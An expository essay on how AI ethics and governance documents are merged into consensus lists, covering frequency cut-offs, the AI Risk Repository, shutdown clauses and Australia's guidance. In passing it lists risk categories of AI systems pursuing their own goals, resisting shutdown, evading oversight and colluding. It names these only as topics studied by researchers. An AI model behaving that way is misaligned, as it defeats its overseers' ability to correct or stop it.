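The commitment to halt appears in 6 of the 60 documents in the full corpus (10 per cent), so it falls below the cut-off and drops out. With the same wording and cut-off, it stays if an editor uses only the safety documents, where it appears in 5 of 10 (50 per cent). Neither corpus is neutral, because an editor who starts from the safety documents would drop discrimination, which stays in the full corpus.

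The example also shows how many safety documents the halt would need. If a share *s* of the corpus consists of safety documents, and the rates stay as they are in the table, the frequency of the halt is

0.50 × *s* + 0.02 × (1 − *s*)

This reaches 0.20 when *s* is 0.375, so the halt enters the merged set only once safety documents make up three eighths of the corpus. An editor could move the corpus across that threshold in either direction by deciding whether company policies count as "principles", without thinking about halting. New documents can also move it across over time. If forty more ethics documents appear and none mentions a halt, the halt's frequency in the full corpus falls from 10 to 6 per cent, even though no company has withdrawn anything.

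A lower cut-off would not remove the problem. At 10 per cent, the halt would make the full list only if the rule were "10 per cent or more" rather than "more than 10 per cent".

### What the reporting standards require

Health researchers have published standards that would make choices like these visible. One is ENTREQ, a 21-item checklist from 2012. Authors who follow it state which method of synthesis they used and why, how they searched, which documents they included, how many people did the coding, and whether the themes came from the material or from an existing framework. They also quote the sources to illustrate the themes. If the 60-document merge had followed ENTREQ, readers would know which documents it included and could object to the selection.

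The 2019 eMERGe guidance for meta-ethnography has 19 criteria, arranged by Noblit and Hare's seven phases. It is the stricter of the two on disagreement, because authors describe how they handled contradictory studies as well as similar ones, and how they considered alternative interpretations. An editor following it to merge AI documents would record every place where two sources conflicted and what they did about it.

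Reviewers use GRADE-CERQual to rate how much confidence a reader should have in each finding of a synthesis, from high to very low. They judge the methods of the underlying studies, how well the finding fits the data, the amount and richness of the data, and how relevant the studies are to the question. A finding based on one study with little data usually gets a low rating, but it stays in the review, with the rating and the reasons next to it.

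The rating does not apply directly to commitments. A finding that bereaved parents want time with their child is about people in general, so more studies give a researcher better grounds for believing it. But a single document is enough to establish that a company has made a promise. Confidence in a merged requirement should therefore depend more on whether the editor has read the source correctly, and on how firm the source is, than on how many other documents repeat it.

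### How the AI Risk Repository keeps rare categories

The AI Risk Repository is the largest application of best-fit synthesis to AI documents. It collects risks rather than commitments, but grouping them poses the same problem, and Slattery and colleagues documented their decisions in unusual detail.

The search began with 17,288 records from databases, reference lists and experts. Two reviewers screened abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and put those most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when it no longer turned up anything relevant. That left 91 papers to read in full, of which 43 qualified. Recommendations since then have added 31 more, for a total of 74. The criteria excluded documents that were not in English, covered a single sector or covered only one category of risk. A report solely about loss of control over AI would therefore be excluded, however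 thorough it was, while a broad survey with a paragraph on the subject would qualify.

Slattery and colleagues started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. It had six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. When one researcher tried to code 100 risks with it, the risks that most often didn't fit were failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue their own goals, so the team added a seventh domain for them. Coding another 100 risks led to more changes, and coding the remaining 577 in the database at the time led to a third revision.

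The seventh domain is now the largest of all. It holds 26 per cent of the risks in the database, and 78 per cent of the documents mention it. Had the researchers insisted on the original six areas, about a quarter of the material would have been forced under an unsuitable heading or thrown away. This is good evidence for a method that treats misfits as information. (It also shows how much a starting framework can leave out, even a well-cited and fairly recent one.)

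The finished taxonomy has 24 subdomains. Those below include the most common, the rarest and the ones closest to the safety checklist.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 49% | 7% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% | 3% |
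| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

Loss of control has no separate subdomain. The nearest is AI pursuing its own goals, which covers systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight and appears in about half of the documents. Competitive dynamics, which corresponds to the checklist's item on racing, appears in about a fifth.

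The two rarest subdomains remain in the taxonomy because the researchers set no frequency cut-off. They created a category when a risk fitted nowhere else, even if few documents mentioned it. AI welfare, the possibility that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, appears in only two documents and is described as a "minor theme" in the notes on the taxonomy, but it has its own entry. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact with one another, for example by colluding. Five documents cover them, all from 2024 or 2025, so the topic's newness explains much of its rarity. Slattery and colleagues treat the low coverage of both topics as a gap that future frameworks might fill.

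A 10 per cent cut-off would have removed both of these subdomains. A 50 per cent cut-off would have left only five of the 24, and the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals would have missed it by one percentage point.

That near miss is partly a result of how the researchers drew the categories. In an earlier version, misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities formed one subdomain, which the researchers sensibly split because a system's behaviour and its abilities are different things. Of the 72 documents with usable risks, 37 raise at least one of the two, so the combined subdomain would meet the cut-off at 51 per cent. The separate subdomains have 49 and 26 per cent, and both miss it. Combining fine categories with a high cut-off therefore excludes topics that most of the sources discuss in some form, while broad categories would keep those topics but lose the distinctions within them.

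A topic's rank also depends on whether an editor counts documents or separate risks. Multi-agent risks appear in 7 per cent of documents and lack of transparency in 30 per cent, but the two topics would rank equally by number of risks, since each accounts for 3 per cent of those in the database. This is because a handful of documents treat multi-agent risks at length, while many give transparency only a line or two.

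The Repository has also lost some detail. One draft had a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons. The final version puts them in a broader category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and the published revision notes do not mention the move. The category's description still names these weapons, but the coverage figures do not show how many documents raise the issue. The domain taxonomy also places each risk only in its most relevant subdomain, so a risk that belongs in two is counted in just one.

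Slattery and colleagues could not record how likely or how severe each risk is. The percentages measure how many authors wrote about a risk, not how much harm it could do. A document may also describe a risk without containing any commitment to reduce it.

### The MIT and CSET mapping of governance documents

Some of the same researchers have since looked at laws, standards and policies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to classify the contents of the AGORA archive with a language model. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which covered more than 950 documents. An April 2026 update brought the total to more than 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

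According to CSET, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are enough to reveal a model that is plainly bad at the task, but too few to show how well a model recognises rare topics. If AI welfare is as uncommon in AGORA as in the Repository, six documents picked at random would have about a one in six chance of including at least one that covers it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is under way and that spot checks are helping to correct mistakes in the meantime.

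In the updated figures from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks that appear in the most documents are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. AI welfare appears in the fewest, followed by multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power and environmental harm. AI pursuing its own goals and dangerous capabilities are in neither group.

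The two rarest topics are the same as in the Repository, but much of the remaining order differs. Unfair discrimination is the Repository's most common subdomain, appearing in 63 per cent of documents, but it is not in the top five here. Governance failure appears in only 27 per cent of the Repository's documents but is near the top here. Concentration of power and environmental harm appear in 41 and 38 per cent of the Repository's documents, both more often than dangerous capabilities, but are near the bottom here. The taxonomy is nearly the same in both projects, so most of the difference must come from the documents and how the researchers coded them.

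Most of the documents in AGORA are American texts in English that government bodies have proposed, and the majority are federal. As one would expect from such a collection, the sectors with the most coverage are public administration, scientific research and national security. A bill that never passed counts as much as a law in force, unless the user filters by legislative status. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against reading the results as a picture of AI governance worldwide.

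The coding also has a known bias. The model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains language about governance, which may be part of the reason governance failure ranks so high. The effect could be severe for rare topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 1,000 documents really address a risk, and the model wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other 970. The count will be about 79 documents, and more than half of them will be mistakes. Someone merging the documents who relied on that count might leave the topic out, believing that existing rules already deal with it.

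### Frequency and agreement

Someone compiling a consensus list could defend a cut-off on the grounds that the list is meant to show what everybody agrees on, which rules out a commitment found in only 10 per cent of the documents. The large reviews of AI ethics principles rank their themes by how many documents include them, and that is the right approach for a list entitled "what most AI documents have in common".

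But a count of documents measures how often they mention a principle, which is a poor substitute for agreement. Most of the documents that lack a duty to halt are about hiring software or public services, where the question never came up, so the omission doesn't imply opposition. The method that labels each study as supporting, contradicting or neutral distinguishes omission from opposition. In the invented corpus of 60 documents, six contain the halt. Suppose the other 54 don't mention it, and that 15 documents call for developers to publish their model weights while nine oppose this. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, the consensus list leaves out the halt, which no document opposes, but includes publishing the weights, which 25 per cent of the documents support and more than a third of those that address the subject oppose.

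Silence can be a kind of disagreement. A company that knows about the duty to halt and leaves it out of its own policy has probably decided against it, and an editor should not count that company as a supporter. To tell disagreement from irrelevance, the editor has to judge whether each document could have been expected to address the duty. This takes longer than counting, but a consensus list is supposed to convey this information.

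Counting also favours older concerns, because a topic needs years to spread through dozens of documents. Multi-agent risks had barely begun to spread when Slattery and colleagues did their coding. AI capabilities are changing quickly, so a list limited to what most documents already contain will tend to leave out the newest dangers, some of which may be the most serious.

Not every rare statement deserves a place. Some are rare because they are eccentric, or because other authors considered them and found them unworkable, and a merged set of 600 items would defeat the purpose of merging. An editor can reasonably consider frequency when choosing between two minor points on documentation, but rarity is a bad reason to leave out a commitment whose absence could lead to many deaths. The editor can include such a commitment and print the number of documents next to it, as the health researchers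 do with their findings, so that readers can see that only six contain it.

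## Writing the merged requirement: binding force, conditions and thresholds

Once the statements are grouped, a drafter turns each group into a single requirement. The statements in a group usually differ in who has to act, when and how, and in how binding the duty is, so the drafter has to decide which statement's version to use for each part.

### Four drafting rules

Suppose one source gives a company 45 days to notify people of a data breach and another gives it 48 hours. A drafter could follow any of four rules:

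- *Union* keeps everything. The merged requirement contains both deadlines.
- A *strictest-rule merge* keeps the most demanding version, here 48 hours. Butt and colleagues used this rule for transport systems.
- The *lowest common denominator* keeps only what every source already requires. A company that meets the 48-hour deadline also meets the 45-day one, so the merged deadline is 45 days.
- A *common core with additions* states the shared part once and lists what each source adds. The core is notice within 45 days, and a labelled addition gives the 48-hour deadline where it applies.

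A drafter in a hurry may follow none of them and write "notify people promptly". That wording is weaker than the lowest common denominator, since a company could argue that 60 days was prompt.

### When one clause is stricter than another

Let C(A) be the set of all the ways an organisation could behave that comply with clause A. Clause A is stricter than clause B if C(A) lies inside C(B) and is smaller, so that anyone who complies with A automatically complies with B. (The sets used earlier for matching contained the things a clause requires. These contain behaviours, so the direction reverses: a clause that requires more leaves fewer ways to comply.)

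| Relation | Meaning | What a drafter can do |
|---|---|---|
| C(A) = C(B) | Equally strict | Keep either |
| C(A) ⊂ C(B) | A is stricter | Keep A |
| The sets overlap, but neither contains the other | Neither is stricter | Keep both |
| C(A) ∩ C(B) = ∅ | Nobody can comply with both | Keep them apart and say where each applies |

Mathematicians call this a *partial order* because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The drafting rules can be placed in this order. A union requires an organisation to satisfy every clause, which leaves it C(A) ∩ C(B), while the lowest common denominator requires it to satisfy only one, which leaves it C(A) ∪ C(B).

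Real clauses are often impossible to rank because they differ in more than one respect. According to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026*, Wisconsin requires notice of a breach within 45 days, even if the thief obtained only account numbers. In Minnesota, account numbers alone may not be enough without another identifier, such as a name. A bill in Minnesota would have set a 48-hour deadline. If it had passed and left the trigger unchanged, a company with customers in both states would have faced these deadlines:

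| What the thief obtained | Wisconsin | Minnesota with the bill | To comply with both | Strictest version of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and account numbers | 45 days | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Account numbers alone | 45 days | No notice | 45 days | 48 hours |

Minnesota would have had the stricter deadline and Wisconsin the stricter trigger, so neither law would have been stricter overall. If a drafter takes the strictest version of each part separately, as in the last column, the merged rule sets a 48-hour deadline for stolen account numbers, which neither state would have required.

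The more ways laws can differ, the less often one will be stricter than another overall. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compares the laws of the fifty states and the District of Columbia on 50 questions. One state's law is stricter overall than another's only if it is at least as strict on every question that affects what a company must do. Some clauses can't be ranked even on a single point. A 45-day deadline, for example, can't be ranked against a "reasonable" time, which is the standard in most states. Definitions can also change the ranking. *Comparing and Analyzing Definitions in Multi-Jurisdictions* (Ghanavati and Breaux, 2015) presents a method for comparing definitions, because jurisdictions may use different terms to express their conditions.

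Binding force is separate from this ordering. "Shall keep logs" and "should keep logs" describe the same behaviour but differ in what happens to an organisation that keeps none. If a drafter takes the behaviour from a voluntary guide and the "shall" from a statute, the merged set will contain a legal duty that no legislature has enacted.

### Requirements water marking

Companies that operate under several conflicting laws have long had this problem. *A cross-domain empirical study and legal evaluation of the requirements water marking* (Gordon and Breaux, 2013) presents a framework that reconciles the requirements of several jurisdictions into a single standard of care, which can be high or low. A company that follows the high water mark meets the strictest version of each requirement everywhere it operates, even where the law requires less. The low water mark is the least the company could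 do, and doing only that may break the law in stricter jurisdictions.

Gordon and Breaux tested the framework on two sets of American laws. It cut the number of requirements by 76 per cent for breach notification laws in eight jurisdictions, but by only 15 per cent for laws on keeping medical records in four.

The number of jurisdictions explains only a small part of this gap. Merging eight identical laws would remove 87.5 per cent of the requirements, and the breach laws came close to that maximum. For four identical laws the maximum is 75 per cent, and the medical records laws reached a fifth of that. The breach laws evidently had far more in common. A large reduction therefore does not show that a merge was careless, and a small one may only mean that the sources had little overlap.

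Laws on keeping records also show why a high water mark does not always exist. Suppose one state requires hospitals to keep a record for ten years and another requires them to delete it after seven. Each law is strict, the first to support care and the second to protect privacy, and no hospital can obey both for the same record. Gordon and Breaux designed the framework to expose such conflicts and trade-offs so that the company has to deal with them. Gordon (2013) adds in *The regulatory world and the machine* that the framework keeps merged requirements traceable to the original legal text, so a lawyer can check where each one came from.

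A company can choose to follow the strictest of several requirements, but a legislature that replaces several laws with one has to decide whose protection to reduce or extend. When an American president proposed a national standard for data breach notification, some privacy advocates feared that it would override stricter state laws. *Examining the President's proposed national data breach notification standard against existing legislation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called these fears overstated, partly because the proposal would override state law only on breach notification. This answers the worry that states would lose their other data security rules, but not the worry that they would lose stricter notification rules.

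### Three shutdown clauses, merged four ways

Water marking was designed for laws, which are all binding. AI documents also differ in binding force. The table below compares three clauses on stopping an AI system (item 5 of the safety checklist). The first column follows the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's article on human oversight. The other two give NIST's subcategory MANAGE 2.4 and the passage on overriding systems in the OECD's Recommendation.

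| | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The provider, who equips the people assigned to oversee the system | The organisation, by implication | Nobody in particular |
| Systems covered | High-risk | All | All |
| Trigger | None: the overseers decide | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use | Risk of undue harm, or undesired behaviour |
| Action | Enable overseers to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state | Assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating the system, and apply the mechanisms | Be able to override, repair or safely decommission the system |
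| Qualifier | "As appropriate and proportionate" | None | "As appropriate" |
| Force | Law, but not until December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary | Not legally binding |

None of the three provisions is stricter than either of the others. If a system does exactly what its maker intended and seriously harms people, the OECD's trigger applies but NIST's does not. If people start using a translation tool to write poems and everyone is happy with the results, only NIST's trigger applies. In both cases, if the system is high-risk, Article 14 requires a way to stop it but lets the overseers decide whether to do so.

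NIST's *Manage*, a page of suggestions for carrying out this part of the framework, fills some of the gap. Its notes on MANAGE 2.4 list more situations in which deactivation may be necessary, including when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance. A drafter who works only from the numbered subcategories will miss these situations, as well as the halt sentence.

The four rules might produce the following requirements.

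| Rule | Merged requirement |
|---|---|
| Union | Providers shall, as appropriate and proportionate, enable overseers to intervene in a high-risk system or halt it in a safe state. Organisations assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating any system that departs from its intended use, and apply the mechanisms. It should be possible, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission any system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. |
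| Strictest rule | Everyone who provides or uses an AI system must name a person who can halt it in a safe state at any time, and who must deactivate it if it departs from its intended use, risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. |
| Lowest common denominator | Where appropriate, someone should be able to intervene in a high-risk AI system that departs from its intended use and behaves in an undesired way. |
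| Common core with additions | Someone should be able to intervene in an AI system that goes wrong. *EU law, high-risk systems:* the provider enables overseers to halt the system in a safe state, as appropriate and proportionate. *NIST, voluntary, all systems:* the organisation assigns responsibility for deactivation and applies it when a system departs from its intended use. *OECD, non-binding, all systems:* the same goes for systems that risk undue harm, with repair as an alternative. |

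The next table compares each result with the sources.

| Rule | Actor | Trigger | Action | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Strictest rule | Widened to everyone | Widened to any of the triggers | Raised to a duty to deactivate | Raised to "must" for all systems |
| Lowest common denominator | Lost | Narrowed to cases that meet both triggers | Reduced to "intervene" | Lowered to "should" |
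| Common core with additions | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, with a label |

The union loses nothing, but it is three separate requirements printed together. If a drafter combines them into one sentence beginning "As appropriate, organisations should", the qualifier will also apply to NIST's clause, which had none. That weakens NIST's clause, even though the sentence keeps every duty.

A company could sensibly adopt the strictest-rule version as its own policy because it looks safest, but it shouldn't be presented as a summary of the sources, since none of them requires the maker of a spelling checker to appoint someone to switch it off. The strictest rule could also do harm, because a hospital that deactivates a diagnostic system as soon as it departs from its intended use may leave doctors without a replacement. NIST recommends procedures that limit such disruption, such as backup systems.

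If the merged requirement keeps only what the source documents have in common, shutdown is no longer a separate commitment. A provider could then offer a way to correct individual outputs, provide no way to halt the system and still claim to comply.

The common core keeps the most information in a usable form, but it needs more words and more upkeep. It is the best choice when readers need to know which parts are law. The additions have to stay attached to the core sentence, even when someone copies it into a slide, because the core alone is as weak as a lowest-common-denominator merge.

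myctrl.tools' *AAT-15.2* shows a subtler change. It reproduces a shutdown control from the Secure Controls Framework and lists mappings to both the NIST framework and the AI Act. The control repeats NIST's three verbs and trigger almost word for word. But where NIST's mechanisms are for deactivating the system, the control's mechanisms are "to define the criteria and responsible party(ies)" for deactivating it. Under a literal reading, a company could comply with a document that names a manager and lists some criteria, even if nobody had built an off switch. Another control in the Secure Controls Framework may cover the switch, but anyone who relies on this one because its wording is so close to NIST's could easily miss the difference.

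### Australia's ten guardrails and six practices

Australia's AI guidance is a rare real example of condensation that can be followed clause by clause. In September 2024 the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, whose full text is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*. In October 2025 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. The total of numbered actions fell from 116 to 74, although many of the new actions have several lettered parts.

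The National AI Centre explains that most of the industry stakeholders it consulted wanted simpler, more streamlined guidance, particularly for smaller companies. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29 per cent had put the relevant practices in place. It removed redundant language and extended the guidance to cover developers of AI as well as organisations that deploy it. It also published a crosswalk from the old actions to the new ones, and states that the new guidance includes all the old practices.

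A comparison of the two texts along the crosswalk supports that claim for most subjects, but not for all the details.

| Guardrail | Main destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Practice 1, accountability | Mostly kept, but the channel for staff concerns is absorbed into one for affected people |
| 2. Risk management | Practice 3, risks | Mostly kept, without the instruction to add controls "as soon as is practical" |
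| 3. Security and data governance | Practice 5, testing and monitoring | Mostly kept, though no practice has security or data in its title |
| 4. Testing | Practice 5 | Diluted |
| 5. Human control | Practices 1 and 5 | Diluted |
| 6. Informing users | Practice 4, sharing information | Mostly kept |
| 7. Challenging decisions | Practice 2, impacts | Mostly kept |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Practices 1 and 4 | Diluted for deployers, who once had to share certain information and now share "as much … as possible" |
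| 9. Records | Practice 4 | Mostly kept |
| 10. Stakeholders and fairness | Practice 2 | Diluted: organisations no longer have to set goals for fairness |

The most serious loss is in testing. The old standard required an organisation to set measurable criteria for each harm it had identified, specify the threshold at which it would consider the harm under control, and justify its choice in writing. A system had to meet all its criteria before deployment. The new guidance calls for "clear acceptance criteria" that reflect the system's use and risks, but the accountable person now authorises deployment "based on test results" and records a rationale. That person could release a system that failed a test and still comply by explaining why. NIST's MANAGE 1.1 has the same weakness, because it requires a decision about deployment but not a passing result.

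The audit provisions changed in a similar way. The old standard called for audit teams with the necessary independence and ruled out audits led by the system's own developers. The new action on audits includes neither condition. A separate action requires independent review of tests, which may be internal, for general-purpose systems and some higher-risk uses.

The crosswalk covers only numbered actions, so it omits the "key concepts" printed between them. One was a warning to organisations not to use the benefits of AI to overlook its risks. The new guidance has no such warning, and its steps for assessing risk now include the consequences of *not* deploying the system. Weighing those consequences is reasonable, but the warning was a check against giving them too much weight.

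The titles are a poor guide to where the actions were moved. Guardrail 5 was about human control, but the crosswalk maps its eight actions to Practices 1 and 5, and none to Practice 6, "Maintain human control". In the merge, a role with "sufficient authority to oversee, intervene and be effective" also became a role whose authority the organisation defines.

Most of Practice 6 is new, and much of it is good for safety. Organisations now decide in advance when to terminate a system and who will oversee it, which no guardrail required. Developers build in ways for people to intervene, including a pause, when new capabilities emerge. Elsewhere, the guidance adds tests for cyberattack capabilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a general action on reporting serious incidents. The shorter list therefore covers more of the safety checklist than the longer one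 did, mainly because it now applies to developers. The guidance also adds "restricted and managed access to model weights", but lists it among things for developers to share, so it could mean guarding the weights or handing them over.

Some links in the crosswalk are also broken. It maps one old action to 2.3.4 and two others to 3.5.2, neither of which exists, and maps the action on training needs to a clause about supply chains. The right text is usually nearby, so the crosswalk probably follows the numbering of an earlier draft. But the old standard's instruction that organisations keep auditable monitoring logs has been dropped. The crosswalk links it to a record-keeping part of the introduction that does not exist, and none of the guidance's actions mentions logs.

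### The case for shorter lists

A requirement doesn't protect anyone if the people who should follow it never read it. A small company that adopts half of a short list may well be safer than one that gives up on a long list. The Australian survey found that confidence in responsible AI had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. These organisations rarely have anyone whose job is to work through 116 actions. The old standard was also all or nothing, since complete adoption meant adopting all ten guardrails. *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a guide to the change by the law firm Allens, notes that organisations don't need to implement everything in the new practices at once.

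Shorter lists are also clearer. Several of the old actions overlapped, and when five clauses deal with accountability, staff may each assume that a different one applies to them. Merging those clauses makes it easier to see who is responsible.

The survey shows the problem but not whether the shorter list has improved uptake, because it came out two months before the guidance. The Australian documents also suggest that length and strictness are fairly separate. The National AI Centre published a short introductory version for small organisations alongside the detailed one, so the detailed version did not have to be brief for their sake. Keeping the rule that a system must meet all its acceptance criteria before deployment would have added one sentence.

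## What the large reviews of AI principles did with safety

Researchers began merging AI principle documents almost as soon as several existed. Floridi and Cowls (2019) warned in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* that the number of proposed principles threatened to overwhelm and confuse people. Most reviews from this period describe the field rather than prescribe what to do, so an omission isn't necessarily a mistake. But later authors have used the reviews' headings as a list of what AI ethics requires, and commitments without a heading tend to be missing from their work too.

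The Asilomar principles of 2017 are a convenient example for tracing how the reviews handled safety. Most of the reviews covered them, and they contain several commitments about very advanced AI in only 646 words.

### The Asilomar safety principles

Seven of the 23 principles bear most directly on the safety checklist:

- *Race avoidance* (no. 5): teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.
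- *Value alignment* (no. 10): developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour reliably align with human values for as long as they operate.
- *Human control* (no. 16): people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI.
- *Capability caution* (no. 19): since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
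- *Risks* (no. 21): planning and mitigation should match the expected impact of the risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones.
- *Recursive self-improvement* (no. 22): systems that improve or copy themselves, and could quickly become more capable or numerous, need strict safety and control measures.
- *Common good* (no. 23): people should develop superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that are widely shared, and for everyone's benefit, not that of a single state or organisation.

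This list was itself the result of a merge. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled a long list of views from existing reports, looked for overlaps and simplified it. Small groups at the conference then proposed new principles and sometimes several competing versions of the same principle. The organisers asked all participants which versions they supported and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent backed.

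That cut-off is very high, but it is based on people who had read the wording rather than documents that mentioned the subject, so an idea from a single report could pass. People who supported a principle could also interpret it differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list, agreed with capability caution but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI was coming very soon.

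### How the reviewers worked

For *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) searched documents for keywords on ten topics. They chose some keywords by hand and used software to add others with similar meanings. They counted a topic as covered if any of its keywords appeared anywhere in a document.

The larger reviews relied on people reading the documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, developed their codes from the texts, and two reviewers coded independently. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, marked an issue as present if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in texts so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions.

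In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) divided the reading among ten researchers, and one person then reread every document. They started with a list of principles from earlier reviews and added a new one only if it was mentioned more than ten times and did not fit under any existing heading.

Two other reviews condensed their sources further. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) arrived at five principles. Four are familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, covers both understanding a system and knowing who is accountable for it. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) grouped the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes.

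| Review | Documents | Resulting list |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | 6 | 5 principles |
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 10 topics |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 principles |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 themes |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 issues |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles |

The number of headings in a review has little to do with the number of documents it covers. Hagendorff's review has the most headings but one of the smallest collections of documents.

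### Where the seven principles went

The next table shows where the Asilomar principles fit in the four reviews that explain their headings in the most detail. "Closest" means that the reviewers did not place the principle themselves, and the heading shown is the best fit under their definitions.

| Asilomar principle | Zeng and colleagues | Jobin and colleagues | Hagendorff | Corrêa and colleagues |
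|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Collaboration | No code | No issue | Closest: open source, fair competition and cooperation |
| Value alignment | Humanity | Beneficence, as one way of doing good | No issue | Human-centredness and alignment |
| Human control | Safety | Closest: freedom and autonomy | Human oversight, control and auditing | Closest: freedom and autonomy |
| Capability caution | No keyword | No code | No issue | No principle |
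| Catastrophic and existential risks | No keyword | Closest: non-maleficence | No issue | No principle, but part of a label for long-term concerns |
| Recursive self-improvement | Safety | Closest: non-maleficence | No issue | No principle |
| Superintelligence for the common good | Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Closest: beneficence | Closest: common good | No principle, but part of the same label |

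None of the seven commitments survives intact, which is unsurprising because a heading doesn't specify an actor, condition or binding force. A more useful test is whether the heading would still remind a reader of the commitment.

The reviews preserved human control best. Hagendorff found oversight, control or auditing in 12 of 22 documents. Fjeld and colleagues made human control one of their eight themes and, according to Corrêa and colleagues, found it in 69 per cent of documents. But under the Asilomar principle, people decide *whether* to hand a decision to AI at all. Hagendorff's heading is broader, since it would also cover a company that hands over every decision and audits the results afterwards.

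The heading "value alignment" has lost much of its content. Corrêa and colleagues describe it as a "catch-all" that often means little more than a collection of things people value, such as freedom and privacy. One document under it, from IBM, recommends designing AI to align with the norms and values of "your user group". A system could do that while harming everyone outside the group. The Asilomar principle addresses a different problem, that a highly autonomous system might pursue goals its designers did not intend, and readers would not learn of this problem from the heading.

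Race avoidance fared worse. Zeng and colleagues noticed that "race" can mean competition between developers or a person's ethnicity, and they correctly put the Asilomar principle on race avoidance under collaboration. But the keywords for that topic include "partnership" and "dialogue", so a company that promises to work in partnership with its customers counts as much as one that promises not to cut corners on safety. Companies mentioned collaboration more than other publishers did, but this is weak evidence that they are willing to slow down. The closest heading in Corrêa and colleagues' review would group race avoidance with the free exchange of data and other AI assets, and with fair competition, which could even speed up a race.

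OpenAI made a firmer promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. At least three of the reviews covered the Charter, but none of their headings corresponds to this promise. Hagendorff lists an issue that includes an "AI arms race", but he groups it with military uses.

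The principle on self-improving systems contains the word "safety", so a keyword search counts it as a mention of safety, just as it would count a sentence about safe products. The principles on capability caution and catastrophic risk contain none of the keywords that Zeng and colleagues chose by hand. Still, of the four reviews, only theirs has a heading for advanced AI, and they recommend long-term planning for it.

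None of the lists has a place for capability caution. In one respect this is the smallest loss, because the principle only discourages an assumption and does not require any action. But that assumption may explain why other commitments are missing.

### Why advanced AI got no heading

An earlier version of Hagendorff's review, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), covered 21 guidelines and said the "most striking" omission was that none of them discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats. Yet the collection included the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risks, self-improving AI and superintelligence in three successive principles, and OpenAI's Charter, which is mainly about AGI. Hagendorff's rule that an issue needs a full paragraph to count does not explain the result, because he made an exception for short texts and both documents are short enough to qualify.

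Rarity doesn't explain the lack of a row for AGI either. The earlier version has a row for the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and low-paid data labelling, which Hagendorff found in only one document. A row for AGI would have had at least two documents.

In the published version, Hagendorff distinguishes unjustified omissions from justifiable ones, and he considers the omission of AGI justifiable because the technology is "purely speculative". He adds that fear of superintelligence is more common among people without technical experience in AI. Some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles from the Asilomar conference, which is evidence against that claim, although people who attend such a conference are not typical of the field. Hagendorff also concedes that many in the AI community consider AGI likely, and that guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some lines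 of research. His judgement was common in 2020 but looks weaker now that companies have set thresholds for AI that automates AI research.

The mistake spread to a later review by Corrêa and colleagues, which lists the lack of discussion of long-term risks among the findings that motivated it. The review recorded such risks under a separate label for each document's time horizon instead of as a principle. Only 1.5 per cent of documents (three of the 200) were mainly about the long term, which Corrêa and colleagues take as a sign of low attention. But another 52 per cent were about both the short and the long term, a category that can include existential risk alongside job losses and environmental damage. The share of documents that mention existential risk could therefore be anywhere from very small to more than half.

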